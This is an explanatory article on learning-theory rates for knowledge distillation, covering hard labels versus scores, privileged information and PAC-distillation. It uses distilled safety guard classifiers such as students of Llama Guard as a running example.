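# Fast learning rates when a small classifier is trained to copy a large one

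## Distillation, learning rates and what it means to match a teacher

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning technique for replacing a large model with a small one. Engineers run the large model, the *teacher*, on a set of n inputs, the *transfer set*, and train a small model, the *student*, to reproduce its outputs. The teacher stays fixed while the student learns, and afterwards the student works alone, using a fraction of the teacher's computation. Learning theory, the field that relates a classifier's errors to the number of examples it was trained on, covers how large n must be before the two models make the same decisions and how fast the mismatch shrinks as n grows.

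Guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, are a good example. Open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need seconds per request on a machine without a graphics processor. To avoid this delay, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained smaller students using Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. The teacher labeled roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in about 7.9 hours, at 3.4 prompts per second. The neural students ranged from about 4 million parameters to half a billion. The 66-million-parameter DistilBERT student classifies a prompt in roughly 24 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor. *HarmAug* (2024) describes a similar student with 435 million parameters,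 whose scores are comparable to those of guard models with over 7 billion.

The idea is much older than guard models. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) started from ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which were accurate but far too large for a hearing aid or a search engine. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the method as passing unlabeled data through the ensemble, collecting its scores, and training a small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). On a standard test of handwritten digits, that paper's large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained the usual way made 146.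 The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

The small network may have disagreed with the large one on many digits, even though it made 74 errors and the large one made 67. If they misclassified entirely different digits, they disagreed on 141 of them.

### Three error rates

The teacher and the student each have an error rate against the truth. Their *disagreement* is a separate quantity, the probability that they give different decisions on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, writes it as P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], where f is the teacher and g is the student. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, call this the transfer risk.

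A short argument connects them. Suppose the student is wrong on some input. Either it gave the same decision as the teacher, and then the teacher was wrong too, or it gave a different one, and then the input counts toward the disagreement. Hence

student's error ≤ teacher's error + disagreement.

If the teacher errs on 5% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on 1%, then by the triangle inequality the student errs on at least 4% and at most 6%.

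Going the other way, from the two error rates to the disagreement, gives very little. The recipe with Llama Guard shows how little. Its benchmark has 6,361 prompts, labeled independently of the teacher. On the plain question of whether to block a prompt, da Cruz Filho and colleagues count 29 false alarms and 1,520 misses for the teacher, an error rate of 24.4%. Their half-billion-parameter student made 23 false alarms and 1,683 misses, or 26.8%. From those totals the disagreement could be anything from 2.5% to 51%. DistilBERT came out at 21.7%, better than its own teacher, though with twice the false alarms. A perfect copy could never do that, since, as Ba and Caruana point out, it would repeat the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. (Nine in ten prompts in this benchmark are harmful, so none of these figures is an error rate on ordinary traffic.)

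The researchers kept the teacher's labels out of the benchmark so that scores would measure agreement with the truth rather than with the teacher. That is the right precaution when choosing a filter, but finding out how many examples a copy needs requires measuring its agreement with the teacher. The teacher's own error doesn't change as n grows, so the disagreement is the part of the inequality that a larger transfer set can reduce. Measuring it requires fresh inputs and a run of the teacher, but no human annotator. However, it doesn't show which of the two was right when they differ. Low disagreement also means little on its own where harmful inputs are rare, since a student that passes everything then agrees with the teacher almost always.

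### Why copying can be fast

Training picks the student from a *function class*, the set of all classifiers it could become. For a linear student on given features, the class contains a classifier for every possible setting of the weights. The richer the class, the more examples training needs to find the right member. In learning theory, a number d, the *capacity*, measures this richness.

The error above the best that the class can achieve may fall at a *slow rate*, like √(d/n), or at a *fast rate*, which is faster than 1/√n and typically like d/n. The fast rate can be proved in a paragraph, and textbooks such as *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) treat it as a starting point.

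Take a class H with finitely many members, and assume that the teacher's decision rule is one of them. Draw n inputs independently from the distribution, collect the teacher's decisions, and keep any candidate that matches all of them. There is always at least one, namely the teacher's own rule. Now consider a bad candidate, one that disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of inputs or more. It matches the teacher on a single random input with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). A candidate that is off on 1% of inputs survives a thousand examples about once in 23,000 tries. There may be many bad candidates, but never more than |H|, and the chance that at least one of them survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, |H|·e^(−εn). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve:

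ε = ln(|H|/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate disagrees with the teacher on less than this share of inputs. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. A linear student with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 11,090. With a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound on disagreement is about 1.1%.

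The proof leans on the fact that one mismatch is enough to discard a candidate. Noisy labels take that away. If the label of an input is partly a matter of chance, as it is when human annotators contradict each other, even the best rule in the class will miss some labels, and the trainer has to compare how often candidates are wrong. Frequencies in a sample wobble. It's the problem of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 50% + ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. In the formula, the probability that a candidate's observed error strays from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), and the ε in the exponent has become ε². The same sum over candidates now gives

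ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)).

For the student with 1,000 weights, this is 7.4%. The candidate with the fewest observed errors may be worse than the best one by twice that, about 15%, compared with 1.1% under the noise-free guarantee.

Weights that can take any real value make H infinite, and ln|H| is then useless. The usual replacement is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers without an offset it equals the number of weights, as Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, note, so d = 1,000 in the example. Leaving out constants and the term for δ, the two rates look like this:

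| Examples n | Slow rate √(d/n) | Fast rate d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) gives the optimal number of examples for a given accuracy, again up to constants. It is (d + log(1/δ))/ε if the class contains the rule behind the labels, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in general. With d = 1,000, getting within 0.1% takes about a million examples in the first case and about a billion in the second. At the Llama Guard recipe's 3.4 prompts per second, labeling a million examples takes about three and a half days, and labeling a billion takes more than nine years.

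These formulas took a long time to settle. Keeping any classifier that fits all the examples costs an extra logarithmic factor in the standard analysis. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, finally proved a bound without one. His method belongs to a family of algorithms that, as *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) explains, may return a classifier from outside the class, which is awkward for anyone who needs a student of a fixed form. The ground between the two rates was closed only recently. Write L* for the smallest error that any member of the class achieves. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

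√(L*·d/n) + d/n,

again without the term for δ, and an older lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this form in the worst case. At L* = 0 only the fast term remains. Once L* exceeds d/n, the square root takes over. The result settles the shape of the curve, and it should not be read as a forecast for any actual student: the constant in the theorem is 7·10⁸, so with d = 1,000 the guarantee is empty until n reaches several hundred billion. That's a property of the proof technique, presumably, more than of learning itself, but it is a reason to treat the table above as a comparison of slopes.

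Noise doesn't always lead to the slow rate. Suppose that the best possible rule belongs to the class and that each label is wrong with probability at most ν, where ν is below one half. Balcan and Haghtalab show that about d/((1 − 2ν)ε) examples are then enough. This is still the fast rate, and when ν is 10% it requires only 25% more examples than without noise. On every input where a candidate disagrees with the best rule, its expected error is higher by at least 1 − 2ν. A candidate with nearly the best error must therefore agree with the best rule on nearly all inputs. The two then differ on so few examples that chance has little effect on the comparison between them. The slow rate comes from the worst case, for instance when labels are close to a coin toss over much of the input space.

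In distillation, a fixed teacher that always returns the same decision for the same input produces no label noise. Even if the teacher is badly wrong about the world, that makes no difference when the goal is to copy it. When the labels are the teacher's decisions, L* is the smallest disagreement with the teacher that any classifier in the student's class achieves. This quantity is the *approximation gap* τ. If the class contains the teacher's rule, τ is zero and the survival argument applies unchanged. If it doesn't, the student's disagreement with the teacher can't fall below τ, and the slow rate may return even without noise.

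### What the trainer can get from the teacher

The survival argument assumed that the trainer collects outputs on random inputs. That is the weakest of three kinds of access, and the other two can change the rate completely.

Suppose a teacher reads a single number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a message's words that appear on a blocklist, and flags everything above some cut-off. Suppose also that inputs are spread evenly over that range. With n random examples, the trainer learns that the cut-off lies between the highest unflagged and the lowest flagged example, a gap that shrinks like 1/n. Reducing disagreement to one input in a million therefore takes about a million examples. If the trainer can choose the inputs, it can test the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on. Each test halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so twenty tests reach the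 same accuracy. If the trainer has the teacher's weights, it can read the cut-off directly and needs no examples.

The same ordering can hold for more realistic teachers. Boix-Adserà compares the best known guarantees for a target that is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, with s nodes over p yes/no inputs. If the learner sees random examples, the time and the number of examples grow like p^(O(log s)). If it can choose the inputs, and the input distribution is uniform, the time is about p²·s^(O(log log s)). If it has the weights of a neural network that implicitly computes the tree, the time is polynomial in p, s and the size of the network's internal representation. This last result assumes that the intermediate steps of the tree appear as linear functions of the network's internal activations. He found experimentally that this can hold for networks trained to learn a decision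 tree.

Having the teacher's weights changes what the data are for, but the trainer generally still needs data to find out which inputs occur in practice. In Boix-Adserà's setting, with countable classes and a teacher that the student's class can match to any accuracy, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, regardless of d. The theorem bounds the number of examples but not the computing time.

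For guard models, the choice depends partly on licensing. Anyone can download an open teacher and use all three kinds of access, while a teacher behind a paid interface provides only its outputs. Even trainers who have the weights often use only the outputs. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did this with prompts that others had already collected. *HarmAug* takes a small step toward chosen inputs by using a language model to write additional harmful instructions for training.

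### Inputs near the boundary

Most classifiers compute a *score*, a real number such as a probability, and compare it with a threshold to make a decision. A slightly inaccurate copy goes wrong on inputs whose score is close to the threshold, so it matters how common those inputs are. The *margin condition* limits this by requiring that the probability that the teacher's score lies within t of the threshold is at most C·t^α, for some constants C and α.

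The exponent α describes how quickly the share of inputs with scores near the threshold shrinks as the interval around it narrows. If the scores are spread evenly around the threshold, an interval twice as wide contains twice as many inputs, and α is 1. If the scores become sparser toward the threshold, as they do between two clusters, α is larger. With C = 1, at most 5% of inputs have scores within 0.05 of the threshold when α = 1, and at most 0.25% when α = 2. If there is a gap around the threshold with no scores in it, the condition holds for every α, however large. If the scores are concentrated at the threshold, α is small, and α = 0 rules out no distribution.

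The condition comes from the study of noisy labels. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007), the score is the true probability that an input belongs to the class and the threshold is one half, so the condition means that inputs with a probability near one half are rare. Under this condition, Audibert and Tsybakov obtained rates faster than 1/√n, and in some cases faster than 1/n, which had been the conjectured limit. In distillation, the condition applies to the teacher's score instead, and it turns a bound on how far the student's scores are from the teacher's into a bound on how often their decisions differ.

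Most theoretical and experimental results on the speed of copying can be grouped by whether the student's class can express the teacher's rule and whether the trainer sees the teacher's scores or only its decisions. A linear student can express a linear teacher's rule if both use the same features. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a 66-million-parameter encoder can express the rule of an 8-billion-parameter guard model, so τ has to be estimated from the disagreement that remains when more data stop helping. A trainer who sees only the decision, called the *hard label*, can't distinguish a prompt that a guard model rates 0.51 from one that it rates 0.99, because both are labelled "harmful". The recipe above used hard labels from Llama Guard, while Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained on the scores.

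## The original claim: a teacher lets the student learn faster

A score carries more information about an input than a decision does, so it seems natural that a student would learn faster from scores. It is less obvious that the extra information would change the learning rate and not just the constant in front of it. The claim that it changes the rate came from work on a different kind of teacher, one that supplies explanations during training.

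### Facts that are missing at test time

*A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) proposes that a teacher should give the learner explanations, comments and comparisons along with labeled examples. It calls these *privileged information*, because the learner has them only during training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that decides from an image of a biopsy whether the tissue is cancerous. Each training image x comes with a label y and an oncologist's written report x*. New images come without a report, so the classifier can't use reports as an input. A report may still help in training, for instance by showing that an image is a hard case.

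Such hints could change the rate. Noisy labels slow learning because one mistake no longer rules a candidate out. If an oracle marks the training examples that the best classifier gets right, the learner can ignore the rest and discard any candidate that errs on a marked example. A candidate whose error exceeds the best classifier's by ε must be wrong on at least a share ε of the examples that the best classifier gets right, because its extra errors can only fall there. The survival argument for labels without noise then applies to the excess error, which falls at the fast rate.

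Real teachers don't know which examples the best classifier will miss. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, worked out how good a substitute for that knowledge has to be. In their method, Privileged ERM, the learner chooses a classifier for x and a *correcting function* for x*, whose losses replace the oracle's marks. The method keeps the correcting function's losses small and penalizes the classifier wherever its loss exceeds the correcting function's.

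They proved that the classifier's error then approaches the best in the class at a rate of 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof makes the strong assumption that some correcting function reproduces the losses of the best classifier on every example that can occur. In the biopsy case, the reports would have to reveal exactly which images the best image classifier gets wrong. If no correcting function does this, the error bound still converges at 1/n, but to the error of a correcting function, which may be higher. The proof also makes two milder assumptions and requires n to exceed a threshold, which grows when the class contains a classifier nearly as good as the best one but very different from it.

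Pechyony and Vapnik illustrate the gain with four possible inputs on a line. The best classifier errs on 25% − 2ε of examples and a rival on 25% + ε. Ordinary training has trouble telling the two apart until n is on the order of 1/ε², and it learns at the slow rate until then. Over the same range, Privileged ERM with a suitable x* learns at 1/n. With ε = 0.001, the threshold is about 56,000 examples. Beyond it, ordinary training also has a 1/n guarantee, so the teacher improves the rate only below the threshold.

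Pechyony and Vapnik's proof relies on a false claim, that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the capacities of the classifiers and the correcting functions. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) gave a counterexample and identified the error in the claim's proof. Since the capacity enters the theorem as a multiplier, correcting it should leave the dependence on n unchanged. However, Sharoni and Sabato also showed that worst-case guarantees for Privileged ERM can't improve on those for ordinary training unless the capacity of the privileged information is similar to or smaller than that of the regular inputs.

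### From explanations to scores

In learning with privileged information, the teacher annotates examples, while in distillation it is itself a classifier. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, including Vapnik, combined the two in a procedure they call generalized distillation. A teacher first learns to predict y from x*. The trainer then computes the teacher's scores on the training examples, and a student learns from x to match a mixture of these scores and the true labels. The procedure is ordinary distillation when x* is the same as x and the teacher's class is much richer than the student's, and learning with privileged information when x* is an extra description and the teacher's class is the simpler one.

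The original argument for faster learning is about a student that trains on the scores alone. R is the error against the truth, f is the true function, and dₛ and dₜ are the capacities of the student's and the teacher's classes. Each ε is an approximation error, which remains however much data there is. Constants are left out.

| Step | Bound | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The student learns from true labels | R(student) − R(f) ≤ dₛ/√n + εₛ | Assumed |
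| The teacher learns from true labels | R(teacher) − R(f) ≤ dₜ/n + εₜ | Assumed |
| The student learns from the teacher | R(student) − R(teacher) ≤ dₛ/n^α + εₗ, with α between ½ and 1 | Assumed |
| The student learns the truth through the teacher | R(student) − R(f) ≤ (dₛ + dₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ | Follows by addition |
| Learning through the teacher has the better bound | (dₛ + dₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ ≤ dₛ/√n + εₛ | A condition, to check for each problem |

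This α is unrelated to the exponent of the margin condition. The only proved step is the addition, which uses the fact that 1/n is never larger than 1/n^α. Lopez-Paz and colleagues identify three sources of benefit from the final inequality: a teacher class with small capacity, a teacher with a smaller approximation error than the student's, and an α above one half. Even if the inequality holds, it only compares two upper bounds, and direct learning may do much better than its bound.

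The benefit probably can't come from the approximation errors. Whatever labels the student learns from, it remains a member of its class, so its excess error can't fall below εₛ, the smallest that any member achieves. With unlimited data, the bound for learning through the teacher falls to εₗ + εₜ, so the assumptions are consistent only if εₗ + εₜ is at least εₛ. But Lopez-Paz and colleagues justify ordinary distillation by assuming that εₛ is much larger than εₗ + εₜ.

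A small teacher class makes sense for an oncologist's reports, where a simple rule applied to a rich description may be enough. In ordinary distillation, however, the teacher is the bigger model, so dₜ is the larger of the two capacities. If the teacher is already trained and fixed, its own learning curve no longer matters, and the claim depends entirely on α.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues present α above one half as a belief. They argue that scores contain more information per example than hard labels and "should allow for faster learning". They also compare a teacher's uncertainty to the oracle's marks, since the student can use it to identify difficult examples and concentrate on the others. Neither point determines an exponent. The survival argument proves α = 1 for a student whose class contains the teacher's decision rule, but it uses only the teacher's decisions.

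### Gains without noise

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also ran simulations, which show that distillation can help but don't measure a rate. In four of them, linear classifiers with 50 features learned from 200 examples, over 100 random repetitions:

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy | Student alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance to the true boundary, while the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
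| Clean features, while the student's features are noisy | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Only the three features that matter | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features that differ from example to example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The gain with noisy labels is what the oracle argument predicts. With noisy features, the gain is not statistically significant, and the teacher has a lot of information that the student can't use, because the noise can't be inferred from x. All of these results come from a single sample size, so they can't distinguish a better exponent from a better constant. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the benefit shrank as the number of examples grew.

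Phuong and Lampert object that the privileged-information view focuses on the teacher's supervision being free of noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because distillation also helps on problems without noise. In the simulation with three relevant features, the labels follow a linear rule exactly, so the student that learns alone already meets the conditions for the fast rate. A teacher still raises the student's accuracy from 89% to 97%, which noise removal can't explain. The teacher had only three weights to learn, and its scores convey what it learned to a student with 50. Phuong and Lampert's own theorem, for linear students that see a linear teacher's scores, doesn't involve noise removal either.

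### A setting where the rates are exact

Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, study a setting where one can find out what scores contribute without assuming the rates. There are |S| inputs and |A| labels, both finite, and the teacher assigns a probability to every label for each input. The student is a table with an entry for every combination of input and label, so it can express any teacher, and the approximation gap is zero. The error on an input is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Zhao and Zhu average this error over the input distribution.

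Zhao and Zhu compare three levels of information. At the lowest level, the trainer sees only a label drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. At the middle level, the trainer also sees that label's probability, and at the highest, the probabilities of all labels. They give an example of each level from language models. A chat service for GPT-4 returned only generated text, an older service for GPT-3 also returned the probability of each generated token, and anyone can download GPT-2 and inspect it in full.

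The optimal worst-case rates, up to constants and logarithms, are √(|S||A|/n), |S||A|/n and |S|/n. Zhao and Zhu proved that, for each rate, some student reaches it and none can beat it, except that their lower bound for the middle level requires more than two labels.

With sampled labels, the student has to estimate probabilities from frequencies, as with repeated coin tosses. If the inputs are equally common, each is drawn about n/|S| times, and estimating |A| probabilities from m draws leaves an error of about √(|A|/m). Substituting n/|S| for m gives the slow rate.

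When the student sees **sampled labels with their probabilities**, it learns a label's probability exactly the first time that label appears, so errors come only from labels it has not yet seen. A label with probability p stays unseen through m draws with probability (1 − p)^m, so it contributes p(1 − p)^m to the missing probability on average. This is at most 4/(9m) for every p, because common labels soon appear and rare ones carry little probability. Summing this bound over |A| labels, with n/|S| draws per input, gives about |S||A|/n.

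When the teacher gives **all its probabilities** for each input, the student can copy an input's whole row of the table after seeing that input once. The same calculation, applied to unseen inputs instead of unseen labels, gives an average error of at most 4|S|/(9n), which no longer depends on the number of labels.

With 1,000 inputs, ten labels and a million examples, and without the constants, the three rates come to 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

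The teacher's probabilities help only if the student uses them correctly. A natural approach is to weight each example's cross-entropy, the standard training loss, by the teacher's probability for the sampled label. Zhao and Zhu show that a student trained this way converges to the wrong probabilities, because likely labels are both sampled more often and weighted more heavily. If the teacher assigns 80% and 20% to two labels, the student ends up at about 94% and 6%. Training the student to directly match the logarithm of the teacher's probability avoids this bias.

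Zhao and Zhu simulated a hard case for each level, averaging 64,000 runs per point. If the error is proportional to a power of n, that power is the slope of a log-log plot of error against n. With ten inputs and ten labels, the slopes were −0.525, −0.998 and −0.977, close to the predicted −½, −1 and −1. The hard cases change with n. In the one for a student that sees all probabilities, every input but one has probability 1/(n + 1), so on average more than a third of these rare inputs are missing from the transfer set, however large n is. If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, the transfer set eventually includes every input, and this student's error falls exponentially.

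### Two labels

A filter has only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", so the middle and highest levels are the same. A trainer who sees that the teacher gave "harmful" a probability of 0.7 knows that "harmless" has 0.3. The total variation distance is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability of "harmful". Sampled labels give an error of about √(2|S|/n), and a single score per example gives |S|/n. With 1,000 inputs and a million examples, these are 4.5% and 0.1%.

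Zhao and Zhu also simulated a case with two labels, 1,024 equally likely inputs, and a teacher that assigned 75% probability to one of the labels. After 4,000 examples, only about 2% of the inputs are still unseen, and a student given the teacher's scores makes errors only on those. A student given sampled labels has to estimate the 75% from about four draws per input.

The comparison here is between scores and *sampled* labels, so it is weaker support than it looks for the claim that scores produce the fast rate. Zhao and Zhu call the sampled labels "hard labels", a term that in distillation usually means the teacher's top decision. Suppose a guard model assigns a prompt a 70% probability of being harmful. A label sampled from that probability is "harmless" three times in ten, so it is noisy even though the teacher is fixed. The top decision has no noise because it is "harmful" every time.

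A more detailed bound in Zhao and Zhu covers the second case. For a student that sees only labels, the average error is at most about

√(|S||A|ξ/n) + |S|/n,

where ξ measures how far the teacher is from certainty on the input where it is least certain. If the teacher always returns its top decision, ξ is zero, and what remains is |S|/n. The class of all two-label tables has VC dimension |S|, so this is the familiar d/n. Scores can't improve on it in the worst case, because the proof of the lower bound for the highest level uses teachers that are certain about every input, whose scores contain nothing beyond the decision. For a table that only has to match a filter's decisions, then, the fast rate comes from labels without noise, and the trainer can have those without any scores.

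Sampling also does less harm when the student copies the teacher's decisions than when it copies the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives its preferred decision at least 90% on every input, a sampled label contradicts that decision at most one time in ten. Balcan and Haghtalab's result on limited noise then applies, and the student can learn the decisions at the fast rate with about 25% more examples. The student needs many more examples only if the teacher is often close to 50%.

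The belief of Lopez-Paz and colleagues could still hold for other kinds of students. A table has a separate entry for every input, so the teacher's score on one prompt doesn't help with another. A linear classifier uses the same weights for all inputs, and each score constrains those weights more tightly than a decision would. Zhao and Zhu conjecture that for such models with d parameters, the error in the parameters can't fall faster than √(d/n) with sampled labels, or faster than d/n if the labels come with their probabilities. Real filters are also only possible because they generalize to prompts outside the transfer set, which a table doesn't do.

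### Teachers that reproduce noise

Noise can also enter through the teacher's training. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, start from the observation that when large networks fit noisy labels perfectly, they reproduce the noise on new inputs. If 20% of the cats in a training set are labelled "dog", the trained network calls up to 20% of new cats dogs, although it would do best to call every cat a cat.

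Kaplun and colleagues call a training procedure a *sampler* if, over random training sets, the labels it gives new inputs have nearly the same distribution as the noisy labels. A sampler's error against the clean labels is about equal to the noise rate, so it is a poor classifier, but it can be a good teacher. Let γ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the wrong one. They prove that a majority vote of 16·ln(3/ε)/γ² networks, trained on separate samples that are large enough, has an average error of at most ε against the clean labels. With 20% noise, γ is 0.6, and the bound gives about 250 networks for an error of 1%. In their experiment, the noise had almost disappeared with only ten image classifiers.

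Running ten networks on every input takes a lot of computation, so they distilled the group into one student. For each unlabeled image, they picked one of the ten teachers at random and used its label. This made the labels in the transfer set noisy in the same sense as Zhao and Zhu's sampled labels, but the student learned the majority's answer, so the noise disappeared from its decisions too.

When the student copies just one of these networks, the labels contain no sampling noise, because the network always gives the same image the same label. The fast rate then applies if the student's class contains the network's rule. But a rule that labels one cat in five a dog, with no visible pattern, is difficult to express with few weights. For a small student that can't express it, those labels act like noise.

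## Students that can copy the teacher exactly

When the student's class contains the teacher's decision rule, the approximation gap τ is zero, and the survival argument shows that about d/ε random examples are enough to reduce disagreement to ε. The trainer needs only the teacher's decisions on those examples. How far below d/ε the number of examples can fall depends mostly on whether the trainer also has the teacher's weights or can choose the inputs.

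### Random inputs and hard labels

Two lower bounds, which Hanneke cites from older work, limit every method that learns from random inputs. To get a disagreement of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, for any teacher in the class and any input distribution, the trainer needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples and at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). For d = 1,000, ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, the first bound is about 31,000 examples and the second about 4,600. The second bound, unlike the first, doesn't depend on the class. It reflects the chance that a sample misses some kind of input entirely, since a kind that makes up a share ε of traffic is absent from n random draws with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

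A trainer who keeps any student that fits all the labels needs at most on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For some classes, no method that returns a member of the class can do better, a known result reviewed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). A majority vote among several students removes the factor log(1/ε), which is about 7 at ε = 0.1%.

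Voting helps because a majority vote can only be wrong where many of its members are wrong together, and students trained on different examples rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose one student disagrees with the teacher on a region containing a share q of all inputs. A second student, trained on n separate examples, sees about qn examples from that region. By the standard bound, its disagreement within the region is on the order of (d/(qn))·log(qn/d), so both students are wrong on a share of about (d/n)·log(qn/d) of all inputs. If q is a small multiple of d/n, the logarithm is a small constant and the factor of log(1/ε) disappears.

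Hanneke needed an elaborate recursive scheme to divide the examples among the voters, but simpler schemes now have optimal guarantees too. Ben-David and colleagues list bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data, and a vote among three students. In *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), the computation needed to classify an input grows only logarithmically with the number of training examples. Three linear filters still take far less computation to run than a guard model, although their majority vote is no longer a linear classifier.

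Linear students may not need the vote. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, studied linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. They assumed that the inputs have mean zero and a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes both qualify. Under these assumptions, any such classifier that fits on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples has a disagreement of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Linear programming finds such a classifier in polynomial time. The assumptions remove the log(1/ε) factor from the number of examples but not the d/ε term, because Balcan and Long also proved a matching lower bound for every distribution of this kind whose inputs vary in all d dimensions.

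### When the trainer has the teacher itself

The standard model in learning theory is *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives random inputs with their labels, and no other information about the rule that produces the labels. Boix-Adserà defines *PAC-distillation* the same way, except that the algorithm also receives the teacher, for instance as the weights of a neural network.

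The source class F contains the possible teachers, and the target class G contains the possible students. An algorithm (ε, δ)-distills F into G with n samples if, for every teacher f in F and every input distribution, it takes f and n random inputs and returns a student g in G such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

Distillation in this sense is never harder than learning, because the trainer can always label the inputs with f and run a learning algorithm on the results. It can be far easier, as when F and G are the same class and the algorithm can return f without any data. In other cases, the trainer still doesn't know which inputs occur in practice, and it has to translate the teacher's rule into the student's form.

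The first of these problems takes few samples to solve when the student can match the teacher. Boix-Adserà calls F *perfectly distillable* into G if distillation is possible for every ε and δ above zero. He proves that ln(1/δ)/ε samples, rounded up to a whole number, are then enough, regardless of either class's capacity. His introduction states the result for countable classes, but the formal theorem requires a countable set of inputs, meaning one that could be listed in a sequence. Texts of any finite length form such a set, and using them as the inputs makes the proof easy to follow.

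Let X_m be the finite set of all prompts with at most m characters. Perfect distillation has to work for every input distribution, including the uniform distribution on X_m. Under that distribution, each mismatch adds 1/|X_m| to the disagreement, so a student whose disagreement is smaller than this has no mismatches on X_m. Therefore, for every m, G contains a student g_m that agrees with the teacher on all prompts of up to m characters.

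The algorithm draws n prompts from real traffic, finds the length m* of the longest one, and returns the student for that length. This student can differ from the teacher only on prompts longer than m*. If such prompts make up more than a share ε of traffic, all n draws missed them, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With n = ln(1/δ)/ε, that probability is at most δ.

By the theorem, 4,606 prompts are enough to keep disagreement to 0.1% with 99% confidence. By the lower bound for PAC learning, a trainer with only labels needs at least 31,000 examples if d is 1,000, and at least 31 million if d is a million. The difference comes from the number of candidate students. In the survival argument, the sample has to rule out every bad student in the class. Here there is one student for each prompt length, so the sample is needed only to find out how long prompts get.

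The number of samples can't be much smaller in general. Boix-Adserà gives an example in which the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The teacher passes every number, and student i flags every number above i. No student matches the teacher exactly, but for any input distribution, a student with a large enough i comes as close as the trainer wants. Suppose a share ε of the inputs is a single very large number. The trainer can't know how large i has to be unless that number appears in the sample, and it takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε draws for it to appear with probability at least 1 − δ.

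The theorem guarantees that a student g_m exists, but it gives no way to find one in a practical running time. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters, far too many to check a student against the teacher on each one. A model that accepts prompts only up to some maximum length has a finite set of inputs. For finite sets, Boix-Adserà shows that perfect distillation needs no samples. G must already contain an exact copy of every teacher, and the only problem left is finding that copy.

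The theorem also keeps G fixed while ε shrinks, so it doesn't cover a family of students that needs more weights for each gain in accuracy, as one would normally expect when a small network approximates a large one. If the best student in G falls short of the teacher by some fixed amount, having the teacher no longer guarantees that a small sample is enough.

### Reading a decision tree out of a network

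Boix-Adserà shows how to make the search efficient for one kind of student, a small decision tree over yes/no features. The teacher is a neural network that has learned a rule equivalent to that tree. Finding the tree is NP-hard in general if the trainer can only run the network on inputs, so probably no method is always fast. His algorithm also uses the network's internal activations.

Each path from the root of a tree corresponds to a conjunction of tests, such as "contains a link, and comes from a new account, and is not a reply". The algorithm relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*. For trees, this means that each path has a weighted sum of the network's activations that equals 1 if the input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. The weights in these sums must not be too large.

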